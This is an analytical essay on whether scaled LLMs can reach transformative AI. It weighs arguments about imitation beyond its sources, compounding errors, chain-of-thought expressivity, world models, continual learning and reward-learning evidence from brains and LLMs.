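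The improvement depended on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, a model picks moves in proportion to its predicted probabilities. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely move. Suppose that in some position each player finds the best move half the time and otherwise makes one of five different blunders, each with probability 0.1. A model that has learned these probabilities and samples from them is right half the time, like the players. If it always picks the most likely move, it is right every time. This works like a vote among the players, because their errors are split across different moves. But if each player makes the same blunder with probability 0.6, a model that always picks the most likely move makes that blunder every time.

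Zhang and colleagues proved that in their simplified setting a model cannot beat its best source at a temperature of 1, because it only averages the sources. They also found that the gains came mostly from a few positions where a weak player might lose the game with one bad move. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 probably failed to improve because those players' moves varied less, which left fewer scattered mistakes to remove. The experiment refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat its sources, but the mechanism differs from the one Sutskever described. The researchers wrote that the experiment offered no evidence that a model could devise solutions beyond those of a human expert.

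*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested voting and two other mechanisms by training language models on the writings of simulated experts about a fictional world. When each of 100 experts was right about 20% of the facts but their errors were unrelated, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly. A model could also answer almost perfectly when each expert knew only a small part of the whole, by drawing on different experts for different subjects. This worked as long as the experts wrote mainly about what they knew.

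The third mechanism, combining facts that no single expert knew together, was much harder. An example is naming the capital of an author's birthplace when one expert knows the birthplace and another knows the capital. The model got 34% of such questions right, compared with 20% for simple guessing rules. When it could write out the intermediate fact, it got more than 60% right.

A system that combined the knowledge of every specialist and made few careless mistakes would surpass any individual in breadth, and that alone might be very useful in research. However, Abreu and colleagues note that their framework does not cover the discovery of new skills. Their results therefore do not refute Silver and Sutton's narrower objection that human data does not contain discoveries people have not yet made.

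### The compounding-error argument

LeCun made a different objection in talks and posts from 2023 onward. LLMs are autoregressive: each token they write becomes input for the next. Let e be the probability that a token takes the text outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of n tokens is correct is then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

For e = 0.01, this probability is 37% at 100 tokens and 0.004% at 1,000. Training can reduce e, but halving it only doubles the length at which the probability falls to a given level. In slides for a talk at Harvard in March 2024, LeCun called the problem "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

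The formula assumes that every token carries the same risk of error, that errors are independent, and that later tokens cannot correct an earlier error. LeCun himself described independence as a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025).

A better version of the argument does not assume that errors are independent. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, a forum post, quotes a commenter who points out that an LLM learns to predict the next token from human text, but when it writes, it continues from its own text, which is slightly different. In a chess commentary it might write that the queen has been captured when it has not. Chess books do not make that mistake, so the network has never learned how to continue after it. It treats the statement as true and drifts further from anything it was trained on.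 Researchers who train robots by imitation have long known this problem. One remedy, called DAgger, is to collect examples of what the expert would do in the situations that the learner's mistakes lead to. The commenter thought that for LLMs such a dataset would have to be many times larger than the internet, and so would never exist.

The same commenter supported the idea of drift by calculating that the probability of an LLM's output under the human distribution, relative to that of typical human text of the same length, shrinks as exp(−τn), where n is the number of tokens and τ measures the mismatch per token. The post's author replied that this happens with almost any two processes that differ. Two competent people also write differently, and neither needs to produce a text that the other would probably have written. Each step only needs to make sense given the steps before it.

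The writer Gwern replied more briefly that "inner monologue works". An LLM that writes out its reasoning sometimes corrects its earlier mistakes, so the chance of a wrong final answer can fall as the text gets longer, which LeCun's formula rules out.

LeCun's formula can be extended to let the model recover from mistakes. Suppose that a model on the right track goes wrong with probability e at each token, and that a model on the wrong track recovers with probability r. At any given point in a long answer, the model is on the right track with a probability of about r / (e + r). For e = 0.01 and r = 0.1 this is 91%, whether the answer has 1,000 tokens or a million. LeCun's original formula is the special case r = 0. It therefore matters how often an LLM notices its mistakes and whether it can still undo them. It can correct a step in a proof, but an agent that has deleted the only copy of a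 file cannot restore it.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, attack the assumption of equal risk. They cite a measurement that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If k "key" tokens carry most of the risk, the probability of a correct answer is approximately

(1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

where e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. With e_key = 0.01 and no errors elsewhere, an answer of 1,000 tokens with 90 key tokens is right 40% of the time, instead of 0.004%. But if key tokens stay at 9% of the text, an answer of 10,000 tokens is right only 0.01% of the time. The decay is slower but still exponential. Arbuzov and colleagues avoid this by proposing that k grows more slowly than n, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet fitted the formula to data.

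They also point out that accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose by 17.9 percentage points when a model answered each problem several times and took the most common answer. This is weaker evidence against LeCun than they suggest. If 37% of answers are right and the wrong ones are all different, the most common answer will usually be right, even if errors compound as he described.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) distinguishes failing to carry out a plan from failing to learn how to plan. Errors that snowball show how a model can fail in the first way, but showing the second would require separate evidence.

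Later training has weakened the argument most. RL with verifiable rewards has the model write its own solutions, mistakes included, and rewards the attempts that end correctly. The model therefore gets practice at recovering from its own errors, which the commenter had thought impossible. Even so, the trade publication PPC Land reported that LeCun was still calling autoregressive LLMs "doomed" at a seminar in September 2025, and *Shattering the Autoregressive Curse* (2026) still treats early errors that a model cannot roll back as the main structural weakness. An LLM cannot delete a token it has written, but it can write that the token was wrong. LeCun's view in 2026 that LLMs suit coding and mathematics is also hard to reconcile with his formula, since a single uncorrected mistake can ruin a long program or proof.

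### A fixed amount of computation per token

In his Harvard slides, LeCun also repeats his objection that LLMs do a fixed amount of computation per token. A transformer has a fixed number of layers (96 in GPT-3, for example), and each works on the results of the one before. A longer input gives each layer more to do, but the number of layers is the same whether the next token completes a greeting or answers a hard math question.

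Suppose someone lists a long series of swaps among five cups and asks where each cup ends up. The obvious method is to update the positions after each swap, so 1,000 swaps take 1,000 sequential steps. A transformer that has to answer immediately must do the whole calculation in its fixed number of layers. Some long calculations have shortcuts that make this possible, but complexity theorists widely believe that this one does not.

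In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023), William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal worked out how much an idealised transformer gains by writing intermediate tokens before it answers. The gain depends on how the number of these tokens grows with the length of the input.

| Intermediate tokens | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most those that circuits of constant depth can solve |
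| Growing with the logarithm of the input length | Only slightly more |
| Growing in proportion to the input length | Also every problem that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can solve, including the cups |
| Growing as any fixed power of the input length | Exactly those that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

Polynomial time means the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. Sorting a list and finding the shortest route on a map can both be done in polynomial time. The gain comes from each new token passing through all the layers again and building on the tokens before it, so the text serves as working memory. In the cup problem, the transformer can write down the positions after each swap.

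LeCun's premise is therefore correct for a single token, but his conclusion fails for an LLM that reasons in writing. Sutskever had made the same point informally to Patel in March 2023, saying that models were bad at reasoning in several steps when they could not think out loud and "quite good" when they could. Merrill and Sabharwal's result has two limits. It shows that suitable weights exist for each problem, but not that training will find them, and a real LLM can keep only a limited amount of text in its input.

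Chain of thought also makes the compounding-error argument more important. Writing out a calculation in 1,000 steps overcomes the limit of fixed depth, but if every step must be right and the model cannot correct itself, each step adds another chance of failure. Both replies therefore depend on the model's ability to notice and repair mistakes.

### The direct approach

Answering these objections does not show that better prediction is enough for transformative AI. Even Sutskever, who told Patel that the existing paradigm would go very far, said that "this exact paradigm" was quite likely not the final form of AGI.

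In April 2023, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, then at the research group Epoch, tried to estimate how much scaling would be enough for transformative AI. Their "direct approach" is based on how much text a model could write before a judge could tell that a human hadn't written it. They reasoned that if a model could write a text as long as a scientific paper before the judge could tell, it could do much of a scientist's work. They treated the result as an upper bound on the computation needed, since some other method might need less.

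Their calculation starts from a scaling law, a formula that predicts an LLM's error from its size and training data. The best known in 2023 came from DeepMind's 2022 work on a model called Chinchilla:

error = 1.69 + 406 / N^0.34 + 411 / D^0.28

N is the number of weights and D the number of training tokens. The 1.69 stands for the error that even a perfect predictor would make, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The other two terms add up to the excess error, which more weights and data can reduce. Chinchilla had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion training tokens, for which the formula gives an excess error of about 0.25.

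The excess also measures how much evidence each token offers an ideal judge, one who knows the exact probabilities of both the human and the model. To reach odds of 100 to 1 that it has identified the writer, the judge needs about

ln(100) / excess = 4.6 / 0.25 ≈ 18 tokens

A sentence would thus be enough to distinguish Chinchilla's output from human writing. For a model's output to remain indistinguishable for 10,000 tokens, the model would need an excess of 0.00046. According to the formula, reducing the excess tenfold takes about three million times as much computation, even with the best balance between model size and data. Reducing it from Chinchilla's level to 0.00046 would take roughly 10^18 times as much computation as Chinchilla used.

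People are much worse judges than this ideal one, and Barnett and Besiroglu adjusted for that. If a person needs ten times as many tokens as the ideal judge, the required computation falls by a factor of three million. The estimate therefore depends heavily on this ratio, which nobody had measured well.

The scaling law is also uncertain in the range that matters. In 2024 Besiroglu, Barnett and two colleagues refitted the Chinchilla data and estimated the unavoidable error at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The difference of 0.13 is nearly 300 times the excess error that the model above could have. Under the new fit, reducing the excess tenfold takes about 400,000 times as much computation, rather than three million times.

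Even a perfect scaling law would only predict error averaged over all tokens, and most of those tokens may have little to do with the skill in question. Arbuzov and colleagues cite a finding that error on the key 9% of tokens correlates strongly with performance on tasks that need long context, while error on the other 91% barely correlates with it. Two models with the same average error could therefore differ greatly in usefulness. The average is also measured by having the model predict human text one token at a time, so it does not directly measure how well the model continues text it has written itself.

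The step from text to work is the weakest. A model can write a convincing report of an experiment that nobody ran. If no one could have inferred the real result from existing knowledge, a judge who sees only the text may accept an invented one. So a paper that no judge can tell from a real one may not contribute to science, and the "upper bound" could be too low. Scientists also handle equipment, question colleagues and abandon failed ideas, and little of this appears in their papers.

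Sutskever later became less confident. In a November 2025 interview with Patel, he suggested that models might not generalize well enough, which could help explain why they did much better on tests than in real use. The direct approach gives a reason to expect that better prediction will keep improving imitation, but it does not show that scaling prediction alone will produce transformative AI at a feasible cost.

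### What a capable agent must have learned

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) ask what any sufficiently capable agent must have learned, regardless of how its developers built it.

Their theorem concerns an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, all of them visible to the agent. It can get from any state to any other, and the rules never change. Someone gives the agent a goal, which may be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between such sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of success is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. A δ of 0.1, for example, means at least 90% of the best possible. Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state. From the agent's choices alone, one can calculate an estimate of P whose error is at most

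√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.105 when n = 51 and about 0.011 when n = 5,001. Agents that can handle longer goals must therefore have learned more accurate models. The guarantee is weak for rare events. If P = 0.01 and n = 51, the error can be as large as about 0.021, twice the probability.

To extract the model, we offer the agent a series of bets. Suppose a button opens a door with a probability of 0.7. Before pressing it ten times, the agent must choose between two goals, that the door opens at most r times or that it opens more than r times. A competent agent picks the more likely goal. At r = 6 it should choose "more than 6", which has a 65% chance, and at r = 7 it should choose "at most 7", which has a 62% chance. The switch at 7 out of 10 gives an estimate of 0.7 for the door's probability. Repeating this for every state and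 action recovers the whole model without looking inside the agent. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the estimate has some error.

Richens and colleagues tried a version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to them, but the recovered models were still fairly accurate on average. The researchers also proved that if an agent only pursues goals that its very next action can achieve, it may be impossible to infer anything about the probabilities from its choices, so the agent need not have learned them.

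The original theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never chooses at random. LLM agents see only part of their surroundings and usually choose partly at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removed both restrictions, provided δ is below one half. The paper also shows that, for agents that do not choose at random, goals with only two alternatives are enough to recover the model.

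The extension shows that such an agent might need very little understanding. Because it has unlimited time, it can achieve the test goals in the partly hidden environment as well as possible by choosing one side of the bet and then moving at random. It needs the right probabilities to make the first choice, but no skill afterwards. If the goals concern only what the agent can observe, it may not need a model of the hidden world. Cifuentes adds that the result might not hold if slow success counted for less.

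Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents, and take this as a reason to build world models explicitly, as LeCun proposes. Their theorem supports the sceptics' view that a general agent needs to know what its actions lead to. But it applies to every design, so an LLM that met the theorem's standard of competence would have acquired that knowledge too, without a separate module for it. As the researchers point out, the theorem does not show that the agent uses the knowledge to plan. It also does not establish whether any LLM meets the standard, or would after more training. Experiments have to settle that, including those that look for world models inside networks, such as one trained on moves in the board game Othello.

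The requirement that the rules never change also matters. Richens and colleagues note that an agent that cannot learn the dynamics of its environment in advance will have to learn some of them as it acts. An LLM with frozen weights would have to learn them from its input alone.

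## Whether a system with fixed weights can keep learning

At the end of 2023, an LLM in use could learn only from what fit in its context window, the amount of text it can take in at once. Developers could train it further, but neural networks tend to lose old skills as they gain new ones, a problem known for decades as catastrophic forgetting. Context windows have since grown to a million tokens or more, and LLM agents now keep notes between sessions. In 2026 Byrnes argued that neither change gives an LLM what a person gains by learning a field. This argument is much more specific than anything in his 2023 post.

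### Byrnes's argument from the number of layers

Byrnes distinguishes keeping track of information from building knowledge. A database can supply a user's favourite colour, but he argues that no set of notes would turn a 15-year-old into an expert with 20 years' experience. His examples of real continual learning are the human brain and RL programs such as AlphaZero. AlphaZero started with random weights, changed them as it played board games against itself, and found strategies that nobody had shown it.

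Similarly, a student in her first week of linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, doesn't understand a sentence about "row operations". After months of study, the connections in her brain have changed, and she can understand the same sentence and use it to learn the next idea.

An LLM with fixed weights has to get from unfamiliar words to a useful next token in one pass through its layers. Each layer can use what lower layers have computed for this token and earlier ones, but nothing from the layers above. When ideas build on each other, as eigenvectors build on matrix multiplication and matrix multiplication builds on matrices, the network must therefore work through them in order, from the bottom layer up. If each new idea took ten layers, for example, a network with 96 layers could work through a chain of nine. Giving the model a longer textbook does not add layers, and at the next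 token the bottom layer starts again from the same unfamiliar words.

In one of Byrnes's two thought experiments, developers remove linear algebra and everything that depends on it from an LLM's training data, then put several textbooks on the subject into its input. He predicts that the LLM could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, even if the input also included the notes of the nineteenth-century mathematicians who invented the subject. Nobody had run this experiment when he proposed it.

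In the other, a large population of AIs spends the equivalent of 100 years in a sealed data centre with no new data. Byrnes based this on the "country of geniuses in a datacenter" that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, uses to describe future AI. Byrnes argues that human geniuses would produce new sciences and schools of philosophy, just as humanity developed language, mathematics and a global economy without anyone supplying the training data. He thinks LLMs would not, however long their context windows, because they would have to make sense of every new concept from their input alone. He allows that they might match what people could do in a minute, since in-context learning can imitate a few steps of weight updates.

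As evidence, Byrnes pointed to the billions of dollars a year that companies spend on training data. He also cited reports from people doing very original work that LLMs fall back on familiar concepts, and the trouble LLMs have with private codebases unlike anything on the internet. He added that mathematicians seemed to agree that LLMs had not come up with useful new concepts, though that judgement predates the largest AI results in mathematics. This evidence fits his theory, but it would also fit a milder one, in which LLMs can learn new concepts from their input, but only slowly and unreliably.

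### Whether training can produce a learner

Byrnes also argues that training cannot give a network with fixed weights a full learning ability of its own. Suppose a transformer is trained to predict the moves of an RL program as the program learns the video game Breakout over a million steps, and the transformer then plays on by itself. An ideal imitator with unlimited computing power would work out the program's learning rule and keep improving by following it. Byrnes argues that a real transformer can only find the closest approximation that its layers can compute, so it will not go far beyond the play in its training data. He extends the claim to LLMs trained with RL. In his view, the only practical way to find out where millions of learning steps lead is to carry them out.

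Readers cited experiments in which networks trained on another agent's learning history seemed to have learned how to learn. Byrnes proposed a stricter test, in which the history ends before the agent has finished improving, to see whether the network gets further than the agent had by then. One reader thought a published graph already showed this, then admitted misreading it. Another had trained a small network to imitate 50 steps of a method for choosing among slot machines, and the network kept learning until the hundredth step. It did go beyond its training data, but the task was far simpler than learning a science.

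Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2023), in *Automating Continual Learning*, had already trained networks to develop their own methods for learning new tasks without forgetting old ones. This counts against the general claim that training cannot produce a continual learner, though the problems were much smaller than those Byrnes has in mind. But their networks change some of their own weights as they run, so the result does not show what fixed weights can do.

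### The reply from written notes

The best reply came from a commenter who pointed out that an LLM does not have to do all its learning in one pass. It can write out whatever its last layer computes as a token, which the first layer then reads, as in Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem about chain of thought. Byrnes grants that an LLM could in principle compute anything this way, since it could simulate any computer step by step without understanding what the computer was doing. He considers this irrelevant to what LLMs will do in practice.

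The commenter had a more practical idea, in which an LLM that has worked out a helpful way to think about matrices could write down a short explanation of it. When the LLM reads this explanation, its early layers could quickly form a representation of the idea, which the system would store and could use when processing later tokens. RL could reward the LLM for writing explanations that suit its own early layers, and for trying a different explanation when one fails.

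Byrnes answered that the textbooks in the input already contain good explanations, so the LLM's notes only add more textbook, and the LLM still has just one pass to understand all of it. He thinks no text could explain eigenvectors in a single pass to an LLM that had never seen any linear algebra.

In the five-cups problem, a transformer can write the cups' positions after 999 swaps in five symbols and use them without knowing anything about the earlier swaps. If understanding can be compressed in the same way, a system with fixed weights can keep learning by writing notes. Mathematicians do something like this when they define a term so that they can treat a long construction as a single object. However, a definition is of little use to someone who does not know what follows from it, and that knowledge may be too large or too interconnected to fit in a note. Neither side had measurements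 to show whether it would fit.

The exchange ended without agreement. The commenter had accepted from the start that current LLMs would fail the linear algebra test, and by the end was slightly less confident that a good enough explanation could exist, but still found it plausible for LLMs of the near future, even if the process was messy and very inefficient. Another reader, who found Byrnes's argument convincing, asked whether it would still hold if the transformer's first layer could read the last layer's results for the previous token.

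The commenter's final point matters more for transformative AI. Automating AI research may not require learning as deep as inventing linear algebra did, because the field's main concepts already exist and LLMs have learned them in training. If so, Byrnes could be right about the sealed data centre, and LLMs could still do the research that leads to their successors.

### A language model from 1930

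The linear algebra experiment would require training an LLM on carefully filtered data. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) came close by using only text from before 1931. They trained their largest model, which has 13 billion weights, on 260 billion tokens of books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases. They also trained "modern twins", networks of the same design, on web text.

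The researchers then tested whether models trained only on text from before digital computers could learn to program. Each model was given a few Python functions in its input and had 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. The models trained on old text solved far fewer problems than their twins. Every correct answer from the old-text models was either a one-line program, such as adding two inputs, or a small change to an example. In one case, the input included a function that encodes a message by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and the model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

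The success rate rose slowly but steadily as the models grew. The test is too weak to decide between Byrnes, who could cite the one-line programs, and his critic, who could cite the trend. The models received a few examples instead of a textbook, and they were small by the standards of 2026. They also learned from poor copies of old print. Training on machine-read scans was only 30% as efficient as training on human transcriptions, though simple cleaning raised this to about 70%.

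It is also hard to keep later text out of the training data for such experiments. The 13-billion-weight model had information about the United Nations and the post-war division of Germany because the filter had missed some later text. Levine and colleagues propose testing whether such models can produce ideas that appeared soon after 1930, such as those in Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines. If a model succeeded, researchers would have to check whether its training data included text from after the cutoff. Levine and colleagues estimate that enough historical text exists to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT, which would allow a fairer test of Byrnes's prediction.

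### Memory outside the network

Developers have mostly kept the weights fixed and stored new information outside the model. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, a forum essay, compares such a system to a person who can no longer form memories and relies on notebooks. Chatbots store summaries of past conversations and reread them at the start of new ones. Coding agents load files of project instructions, search for documents when they need them, and summarize hours of work in a few thousand tokens when the context window fills up.

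These methods improve performance. In *Continual Learning, Not Training* (2025), an agent used written guidance from its work on one incident to answer questions about another. Its accuracy rose from 28% to 41% without retraining. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested an agent on chains of linked tasks in an email program, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to a message. A playbook of lessons from earlier attempts raised the agent's success on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. On ten-step chains, success was close to zero with or without the playbook.

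*Prosaic Continual Learning* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes, especially if RL rewards models for writing notes that they can later use. This training method has been outlined but not tested. The results so far do not weaken Byrnes's argument, because notes such as one on how to rename an email label combine ideas that the LLM already has.

### Writing new knowledge into the weights

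Other researchers have tried to move information from the input into the weights. One established method, context distillation, uses two copies of the same LLM: a teacher that has a document in its input and a student that does not. Training adjusts the student's weights until it answers questions about the document the way the teacher does. This works, but every document requires a separate round of training.

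Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026), in *Doc-to-LoRA*, trained a second network to produce the weight changes directly. The second network, which has 309 million weights of its own, reads the document once and outputs a small correction to the LLM:

W′ = W + αBA

W is one of the LLM's tables of weights, α is a scaling factor, and A and B are much thinner tables. If W were 2,000 by 2,000, it would hold 4 million weights. If A were 8 by 2,000 and B were 2,000 by 8, the correction would need only 32,000 numbers.

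In one test, the researchers hid a four-digit number in a long document. After the update, the LLM, which has 2 billion weights, could state the number without seeing the document. Accuracy stayed near perfect for documents of up to 40,000 tokens, although the LLM's context window holds only about 8,000 and the second network had trained on documents of at most 256. On SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages, the corrected LLM reached 82.5% of the score that the same LLM got with the passage in its input. The update took less than a second. On a sample of 100 SQuAD questions, the new method reached 87% of the in-context score. Ordinary distillation with 100 practice questions per passage reached 65% and took more than ten minutes each time.

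The speed is impressive, but the teacher's answers limit what the student can learn. An LLM that cannot make sense of linear algebra with the textbook in its context could teach the student little about it. A system could avoid this by studying one chapter at a time and updating its weights after each, so that it could use concepts from earlier chapters to learn later ones. Charakorn and colleagues' network instead processes the parts of a long document independently and then joins the corrections together. When a reader raised this work under his post, Byrnes replied that the ideas were "cool" but fell short of real continual learning.

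Two designs from Google Research come closer by changing weights as the system reads. According to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, Titans adds a memory network that updates itself whenever the input is surprising. After fine-tuning, it answered more than 90% of questions that required combining facts scattered across a million tokens. A later design, Hope, has layers that update at different speeds. In one experiment, models learned to translate two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. With ordinary in-context learning, the second language displaced the first, but a version of Hope with three update speeds kept nearly all its skill in the first.

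The largest Titans model had 760 million weights and the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, so neither shows how well these designs would work at the size of a leading LLM. In Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, computer scientist Bing Liu said that Hope was probably just forgetting "a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, who led the work on Hope, doubted that Hope was enough for continual learning. Serving such models would also be expensive, because companies now save money by running many users' requests through one shared set of weights.

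### Different kinds of change call for different methods

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* compared eight methods on the same tests, mostly using Qwen3-8B, an LLM with 8 billion weights. Some methods rewrote the prompt, the standing instructions in the model's input. Others changed the weights through RL or self-distillation, in which the model's previous version acts as the teacher. A third group compressed documents. One of these, Hazy Research's *Cartridges* (2025), trains a compact replacement for the intermediate results that an LLM normally stores when it reads a long text.

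| What changed | Test | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| The subject | Tool use, then finance, then biology | Self-distillation ended at or above its starting score in all three | One prompt method gained almost 40% in finance, then lost nearly all of it |
| Particular facts | Monthly changes to Wikipedia | RL gained 1.6 points on changed facts, on average, without damaging the rest | Self-distillation's score on unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 |
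| Slow trends | Predicting share prices from company filings, 2015 to 2020 | Self-distillation reached about 62% on later years | RL and prompt methods got worse on later years |

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* found that self-distillation protected old knowledge when the subject changed, but did badly when some of that knowledge had become false. RL corrected facts well, but the noisy results of the share-price task misled it. Compressing documents did little to help the model learn new tasks. The paper concludes that continual learning consists of several abilities and that none of the methods tested had all of them. The experiments used a small model with extended reasoning switched off, so larger models might do better.

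Researchers disagree about whether larger models forget less. Transformer reports some evidence that larger LLMs forget more. *What are the real problems of continual learning?* argues that scale and pretraining have greatly reduced forgetting. Developers already train each LLM in several very different stages, which would not work if every stage erased the one before. The essay argues that a bigger gap is cumulative learning, where each new skill makes the next easier to acquire. That is close to Byrnes's concern, but the essay suggests that writing notes, retrieving them and distilling them into the weights might be enough to close it. It adds that an AI may not need continual learning to reach any particular goal. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Transformer quotes, thinks LLMs could have a transformational impact without it.

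### How to classify an LLM that learns in use

If one of these methods worked at scale, and an LLM that updated its own weights transformed the world, both sides could claim to have been right. Byrnes expects that someone will eventually invent real continual learning, and that it will consist of explicit code for changing weights. He would count an LLM that trained on its own outputs as a full continual learner, though he predicts that such a closed system would not develop useful new concepts. Transformer calls Titans and the work behind Hope a step away from "transformer-based LLMs", but *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* treats the same designs as parts that developers could add to leading LLMs.

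Such a system would confirm the mildest version of the sceptical claim, that LLMs need an added component, but count against the version that LLMs can never be transformative, even with additions. It would probably belong in category C of Byrnes's 2023 table, which covers systems that resemble LLMs or include one. Most "plateau-ists" expected those systems to fall short too. The system would add little support to the case for model-based RL, because learning from documents does not require planning.

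Developers already retrain their models between releases, which blurs the line between having fixed weights and continuing to learn. A model could work on a problem for months using a long context window, and its successful results could go into the training data for the next version. The series of models would then learn, even though each version had fixed weights. In Byrnes's sealed data centre, this would count only if the LLMs chose and produced the training data themselves.

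It would help to know how much of the system's ability came from learning in use. AlphaZero started from random weights, so all its skill came from its own learning. Doc-to-LoRA's corrections are useless without the pretrained LLM they modify. The sceptics could fairly credit the new learning method if an LLM used it to become an expert in a field missing from its original training data, but an LLM that used it mainly to remember its users and their projects would still be an LLM with a better memory.

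## Evidence from the brain

Byrnes expects a different design mainly because the human brain is already an example of one. Human brains are the only known systems to have built science and an economy from nothing, and they appear to use both reinforcement learning and planning.

In 2025 Byrnes added that the brain's learning algorithm must be fairly simple because the genome, which has to specify it, is small. Evolution also had little time to change the brain after the human line split from that of chimpanzees, yet people with the same brain later built rockets, which have nothing to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes thinks most human intelligence comes from the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which he describes as a roughly uniform learning system that starts from random connections. Nobody knows how that system works. Researchers know more about how brains learn from reward,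 and they had most of this evidence long before 2023.

### Dopamine and the critic's error

*A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward* (Schultz, Dayan and Montague, 1997) reviews recordings from single dopamine cells in monkeys. In one task, a monkey received fruit juice for touching a lever after a small light came on. At first, most of the cells fired a short burst just after the juice arrived. After several days of training, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the juice. If no juice came, the cells fired below their normal rate at the moment it was due.

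The critic in an actor-critic system produces the same pattern. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and later rewards count in full (γ = 1), so that the critic's error is the reward plus the change in its estimate V:

| Event | Reward | V(new) | V(old) | Error | Dopamine cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juice arrives, before training | 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
| Light comes on, after training | 0 | 1 | 0 | +1 | Burst |
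| Juice arrives, after training | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | No change |
| Juice fails to arrive, after training | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Drop |

The error also explains why a rat that has learned that a light predicts food learns nothing about a sound that later accompanies the light, since the food is no longer a surprise. A later review, *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals* (Schultz, 2015), described dopamine cells as sending a global reward signal to the frontal cortex and the striatum, a structure deep in the brain that helps select actions.

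This is good evidence that brains use some form of RL, but not that they plan, because a model-free agent computes the same error.

### The two-step task

Daw, Gershman and colleagues (2011), in *Model-based influences on humans’ choices and striatal prediction errors*, designed a task to separate the two kinds of RL. Seventeen people each completed 201 trials. On each trial, they first chose between two symbols. Each symbol led to its own second stage 70% of the time and to the other symbol's stage the rest of the time. There, they chose between two more options, each with some chance of paying money. Those chances drifted slowly, so people had to keep learning.

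The informative trials are those with a rare transition. Suppose someone chooses symbol A, lands in the stage that usually follows B, and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because A led to a reward. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose B, because B is the better way to reach the stage that just paid. If the win raises the estimated value of B's usual stage from 0.5 to 0.6, and the other stage stays at 0.5, then

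value of A = 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.53

value of B = 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.57

People used both methods. They tended to repeat a choice that had been rewarded, but less so when the reward followed a rare transition. When Daw and colleagues fitted a mixture of the two methods to each person's choices, the median weights were 61% model-free and 39% model-based. In brain scans, activity in the striatum, which researchers had linked to model-free errors, also reflected model-based predictions, more strongly in people whose choices were more model-based.

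The two-stage task needs careful design. Feher da Silva and Hare (2018), in *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, showed that in some modified versions, a purely model-free agent produces the pattern that researchers usually take as a sign of planning. Even in the original version, looking ahead only means comparing two possible stages, which is far simpler than planning a company.

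LLMs also pass this test. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) gave GPT-3 a version in which spaceships fly to planets where aliens hand over treasure or junk. After finding treasure through a rare transition, GPT-3 became less likely to choose the same spaceship, as a model-based learner would. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) later tested 35 LLMs. The commercial models that could solve the task were at least as model-based as people, and GPT-4 was significantly more so.

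Binz and Schulz warned that such tasks may be too easy, and GPT-3 failed their tests of causal reasoning and deliberate exploration. Still, if a pattern of choices on the two-step task is evidence that people plan, the same pattern in an LLM is at least some evidence that the LLM plans.

One LLM also seems to have a parallel to the dopamine signal. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 3 70B, an LLM with 70 billion weights, a simpler two-step task with no random transitions. They used a second network to break the LLM's internal activity into simpler components, and found one that rose and fell with the critic's error (a correlation of 0.58). When they switched it off, the LLM did worse at the task. Training to predict text had apparently produced a small reward learner inside the network, though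 what it learns lasts only as long as the input does.

### Data and computation

People learn from far less text than LLMs do. Someone who heard and read 50,000 words a day for 20 years, a generous estimate, would take in 365 million words, or roughly 500 million tokens. The LLM Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, nearly 3,000 times as many.

*Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on the writer Gwern's website, considers the usual explanations for this gap and finds none satisfactory. One is that people also learn from sight, sound and touch, which supply an enormous number of bits. But most of those bits are redundant, and people who are blind or deaf often have normal reasoning ability. Another is that children choose what to learn from, which in theory could account for the whole gap. This explanation would favour RL agents, since they act to get their own data. The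 essay objects that children choose rather badly, and may watch the same video hundreds of times.

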